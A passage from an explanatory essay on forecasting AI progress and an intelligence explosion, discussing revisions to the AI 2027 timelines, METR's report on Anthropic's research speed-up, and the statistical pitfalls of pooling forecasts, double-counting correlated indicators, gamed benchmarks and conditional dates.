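The scenario also got some political events wrong. It predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority, but the group saw no sign of this. Todd still ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, because superforecasters and most experts were wrong by more in the other direction. He adds that it described what its authors considered the most likely course of events, not their median forecast, so it was meant to be on the fast side.

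Marcus has a mixed record. He correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, but few people had expected it to. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming advances in mathematics, but Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Narayanan and Kapoor have done better on the economy, where AI's effects were still small in 2026. Their forecast covers decades, though, and almost everyone else also expected small effects by now.

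### Does it matter that the dates keep changing?

Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder two years earlier, after moving it to a later date the year before. A critic could reasonably ask how useful a model is if its forecast changes by more than a year every few months and its authors replace the main indicator twice in the same year.

The group replies that it promised to update in both directions as evidence came in, and that it gives its reasons each time. This is a good defence of the April revision, because time horizons had grown faster than the model assumed and anyone could check the figures. The median of a forecast as wide as Lifland's also moves easily, because a modest change in the probability of the next few years can shift it a long way.

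Lifland's August figures imply roughly a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. In November, he thought a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, was more likely than not by the same date. Moving from 20% to 50% is justified only by evidence that is at least four times as likely if the milestone arrives by then as if it doesn't. METR's report might be that strong if AI caused most of the speed-up. If Anthropic had instead found a better training method, as nostalgebraist suggested, the report would be much weaker evidence.

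Nearly all of the change in the forecast came from one investigation of a single company. METR's longer tasks from November, by contrast, would hardly have changed the old forecast, because they gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months and Kokotajlo had been assuming 4 months since April.

Mowshowitz made the opposite criticism, that the forecasters should have changed their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been open about how fast they were progressing internally. He also asked whether people were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. If he is right, the November jump was mostly a correction for having trusted the companies too little. Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic somewhat supports this.

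Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates are too few to show that the group reacts too slowly. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

The Superhuman AI Researcher forecast can be graded at the start of 2028, much sooner than most predictions about a singularity. But the forecast assumes that AI companies and governments do not deliberately slow AI development. If either does so in 2027, a missed date will not show that the forecasters were wrong.

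## Why can the indicators not be combined into one date?

The forecasters in the previous section gave dates from 2027 to several decades away. Those dates are for different events, so their average would not predict when any one of them will happen. Combining the indicators has the same problem, because they also measure different things. In addition, many of them rest on the same evidence, companies train their models to do well on some of them, and much of the best information is secret.

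### A chain of separate events

Forecasts typically estimate the chance of each step on the condition that the previous one happens. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will have taken over AI research by the end of 2028. If it does, the forecaster gives a 50% chance that superintelligence will follow within two years and, if that happens, a 40% chance that explosive economic growth will follow within five more.

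| Event | Latest date | Chance, given the previous event | Chance that the chain gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | 60% | 60% |
| Superintelligence | End of 2030 | 50% | 30% |
| Explosive economic growth | End of 2035 | 40% | 12% |

The first event is more likely than not by 2028, while the whole chain has only a 12% chance of being complete by 2035. This forecaster could therefore give very different dates for the singularity, depending on which event counts as the singularity.

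The 12% covers only this one route to explosive growth. AI could also transform the economy without becoming superintelligent. If that had a 5% chance of happening by 2035 in the cases where the chain breaks, the total probability would be 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.05, or about 16%.

Evidence for one link also raises the chance of the whole chain by fewer percentage points than it raises the chance of that link. If a new report, such as METR's on Anthropic, raised the chance of automated research from 60% to 90%, the chance of the whole chain would rise only from 12% to 18%.

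Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, treat the steps separately in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They report tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI research projects that take months. For the next step, they use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research. If those returns held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

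Time horizons and labour uplift are evidence mainly about the first link, returns to research about the second, and productivity figures about the third. Weak productivity growth therefore doesn't cancel out a long time horizon, and averaging the two would be meaningless.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Indicators are hard to combine even when they all concern one event, because they may rest on the same data. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. They then see two signs, each three times as likely to appear if automation will happen by then as if it won't. Each sign triples the odds, so two independent signs raise them to 9 to 4, or 69%. If both signs rest on the same data, the second adds nothing and the odds are only 3 to 4, or 43%.

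The error grows with the number of signs. Five independent signs of this strength would give 98%, but five versions of the same sign would still give 43%.

Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the signs are conditionally independent. This means that, once you know whether automation is close, seeing one sign tells you nothing more about whether the other will appear. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes this assumption as a common simplification when combining experts' opinions. Several of the indicators of 2026 clearly violate it:

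- METR's published evidence that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rise in those scores and METR's estimate are largely one piece of evidence.
- Cunningham and colleagues, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all used Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI helped them. If the staff overestimated this, all three analyses are affected.
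- Claude Mythos Preview had a record time horizon, looked like a jump on Anthropic's index and led to the claim of a fourfold productivity gain. One unusually large model could explain all three.
- Time horizons, mathematical proofs and most benchmarks involve verifiable tasks. A training method that worked only on such tasks would improve all of these results together.
- Forecasters read the same reports. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report had moved many people towards earlier dates. Anyone who counts METR's report, the AI Futures Project's new date and Patel's new date as three signs is counting much of the same evidence three times.

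Surveys are not fully separate either. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that scenarios such as *AI 2027* have gained traction among AI researchers, so a survey of researchers may partly measure how many have read these scenarios.

Most of these overlaps are partial. If the second sign in the example multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the result would be 53%. Nobody knows the right factor for pairs such as time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the true answer could be anywhere between the two extremes. Economic statistics are more independent because they don't come from tests of AI models, but they mostly concern a different event.

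### Three ways to pool forecasts

One could let each forecaster weigh the evidence and then combine their answers. Forecasting researchers have several methods for combining answers, and the methods can give quite different dates.

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average their probabilities. Another is to convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), average those and convert the result back. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes these as by far the two most studied methods. News reports more often use a third, the median of the dates by which each forecaster sees a 50% chance.

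Here are three invented forecasts for the same milestone. Forecaster A's median date is 2028, B's is 2032 and C's is 2060.

| By the end of | A | B | C | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 20% | 1% | 24% | 12% |
| 2032 | 85% | 50% | 1% | 45% | 28% |
| 2034 | 90% | 60% | 1% | 50% | 34% |
| 2037 | 95% | 75% | 2% | 57% | 51% |

The same three forecasts give dates up to eight years apart, depending on how they are combined. The median of their medians is 2032, averaging their probabilities gives 2034, averaging their log-odds gives 2037, and averaging their median dates gives 2040.

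Averaging log-odds gives a later date here because C is almost certain that the milestone won't come soon, and the method gives near-certainty a lot of weight. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), forecasts of 0.1% and 50% combine to about 3%, while their ordinary average is 25%. Near-certainty that an event will happen also gets a lot of weight. *Aggregating forecasts* combines 80% and 99% into 95.2%, compared with an ordinary average of 89.5%. The median of medians has the opposite weakness, because it would still be 2032 if C's date were 2500.

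The best way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them is right and you have no idea which, averaging probabilities makes sense. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. If the experts reason in similar ways but have seen different evidence, averaging log-odds is better justified, because it amounts to averaging their evidence.

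But averaging experts' forecasts does not add up their evidence. If two experts both start at 20% and each sees a sign that moves them to 43%, every one of these methods gives 43%. If their signs were independent, the right answer would be 69%. Pooling therefore still requires someone to judge how much the experts' evidence overlaps.

Tests of these methods have not shown that one is clearly best. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined repeated forecasts from an AI system and found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, warns that averaging the probabilities of overconfident experts can leave the result overconfident if the experts are too alike. This is a concern for people who forecast AI progress, because many of them read each other's work.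 The review also cites evidence for averaging dates instead of probabilities, and in this example averaging dates gives the latest result.

All of these pooling methods require forecasts of the same event. LEAP's date of 2050, Metaculus's 2033 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 are based on three different definitions, so pooling them by any formula would be a mistake.

### Measures that become targets

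Once people have a reason to raise a measure, it often stops tracking what it was meant to measure. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and it affects AI benchmarks even when nobody is trying to cheat.

Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, points out that benchmarks work best for clearly defined tasks whose results are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks because the model needs a clear signal of success. Test builders and model trainers therefore choose similar tasks, so scores can rise much faster than AI's ability to do other tasks.

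Companies may also optimise their models for particular tests. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own index scores higher than Epoch AI's independent ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that tests drawn from public code and papers can leak into training data, and that companies may leave out weak results.

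When a company trains its models to do well on tests of writing and running code, the higher scores are better evidence for some events than for others. Coding is a large part of AI research, so the scores reflect real progress towards automating research. They are much weaker evidence that AI is about to match people at everything or transform the economy.

Measures of automation inside companies can mislead too. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. That share can't go much higher, however much better AI gets. They also cite a more demanding measure, the proportion of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026 and still has plenty of room to rise. But a company could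 change this figure by changing what it counts as "high-level" supervision.

A company may have reasons both to overstate and to understate the same number. A large speed-up impresses investors, but a twofold speed-up is a warning threshold under Anthropic's safety policy, which gives the company a reason to prefer an estimate just below that. An outsider therefore can't assume that the errors go one way, though this doesn't show that Anthropic slanted its estimate.

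If every company trains mainly for verifiable tasks, every benchmark made of such tasks will overstate general progress, and averaging more of these benchmarks will not remove the error.

### Public evidence arrives late

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that companies could therefore automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

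After an investigation, METR wrote on 5 November 2026 that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public therefore learned this after a delay of just over 16 weeks, about as long as recent time horizons took to double. Even then, outsiders could not check much of METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

If progress is steady, a known delay in the data does little harm, because one can extend the trend to the present. The delay matters much more if progress is speeding up. On the rising curve in the first section, x becomes infinite at year 10. At that moment, an observer with year-old data would see x = 10, which looks like impressive progress but nothing like an explosion.

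The delay also differs between indicators. In December 2026, METR's findings described Anthropic as it was in October, the Federal Reserve's study mostly used evidence from before the summer, and LEAP's forecasts dated from the spring. A date calculated from all three would combine information from different stages of a fast-moving process.

Surveying companies' employees is one way to reduce the delay. Redwood Research considers such surveys one of the best ways to assess models that aren't publicly available, but it complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it arrived at its fourfold figure. Better access would help more. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measures of automation, because existing rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify what to report. Reporting only to regulators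 would protect commercial secrets but wouldn't reduce the delay for the public.

### Dates that assume no slowdown

Many of the earliest dates are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assumed no deliberate slowdown when they chose 2027, although they are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They are predicting what will probably happen without a pause, not that the pause will fail.

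To turn such a forecast into a prediction, one also needs the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall chance is then:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

A forecaster can consistently say that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if development continues unhindered, and that it probably won't arrive in 2027, because development may be hindered. A headline that drops the condition turns the first statement into a claim the forecaster doesn't believe.

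A forecast may also affect the chance of a slowdown. If a government takes an alarming date seriously and acts on it, its actions may make the date wrong.

Other forecasts depend on different assumptions. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while LEAP's 2050 date is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100. Combining these dates would mix answers to different questions, even if the forecasts defined AI in the same way.

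The more useful kind of forecast depends on the decision. A government considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one, while a student choosing a degree needs the overall probability, which accounts for the chance that governments step in.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A company or government can choose several indicators, set a warning level for each, and decide beforehand what to do if an indicator reaches that level. Anthropic's factor of two is one such threshold. People can then prepare without agreeing on what a singularity is or when it will come, and they can't quietly raise a threshold after AI has reached it.

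*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures, including the share of research spending that goes to compute, how researchers divide their time, and which actions AI may take without human approval. The paper recommends using the measures together because none is reliable enough alone. For example, it could be a serious concern if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in its work also rose.

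A set of indicators can reduce false alarms only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose each of five indicators has a 10% chance of crossing its threshold in a year when no explosion is near. If they are independent and any one can trigger the alarm, the chance of a false alarm that year is 41%. Requiring at least three to cross reduces this to about 1%. But if all five rest on the same data and always cross together, the chance is 10% under either rule, and four of the indicators are redundant.

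The threshold chosen for an indicator can be arbitrary. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extended the revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, until it reached $100 trillion at the end of 2031. The group pointed out that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would move the date to spring 2030.

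Companies may also be tempted to game published thresholds. Keeping the thresholds secret would reduce that temptation, but outsiders could not then check whether a company had ignored a warning.

### A distribution for each milestone

Another alternative is to give the probability of reaching each milestone by each of several dates. This keeps the milestones separate and shows how uncertain the forecaster is about each. Lifland and colleagues do part of this by forecasting two milestones separately.

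A median can also be misleading. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that many people expect AGI either before 2030 or much later, because companies probably can't keep increasing their spending on compute at the present rate after that. Someone with this view might give AGI a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and add half a percentage point for each of the next ten years. Their median would be 2040, even though they give AGI only a 0.5% chance of arriving that year. Raising the 45% to 50% would move the median to 2030.

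Few readers remember a whole distribution, though. The title of *AI 2027* made it almost inevitable that readers would mistake 2027 for the median forecast. More than seven months after publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to remind readers that 2027 had not been their median.

Probabilities are also hard to check. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 30% chance isn't wrong if it happens, and forecasters have few chances to build a track record on a singularity. Predictions about earlier steps can help. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, although it put the chance of that prediction coming true at about 6%. It recommended that the company define the milestone more precisely and say what should happen along the way, so that people could test the forecast before its final date.

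### Forecasts under stated conditions

Forecasters can also say what they expect under each of several conditions, such as a slowdown, a shortage of compute or full automation of AI research by 2028. This separates their views on technology from their views on politics, and helps to find the source of a disagreement. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes asking people many conditional questions about the same final outcome, to see which earlier events most affect each person's forecast. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for instance, could each say how likely an intelligence explosion would be if AI had already automated all AI research.

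The number of questions grows quickly, since five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 combinations. Most of those combinations will never happen, so nobody can check the forecasts for them.

People also have to accept the terms of the question. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* notes that people who disagree often see the world differently and may not divide it into the same events. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence an unhelpful concept, so asking them what would happen two years after it arrived might reveal little about why they expect slow change.
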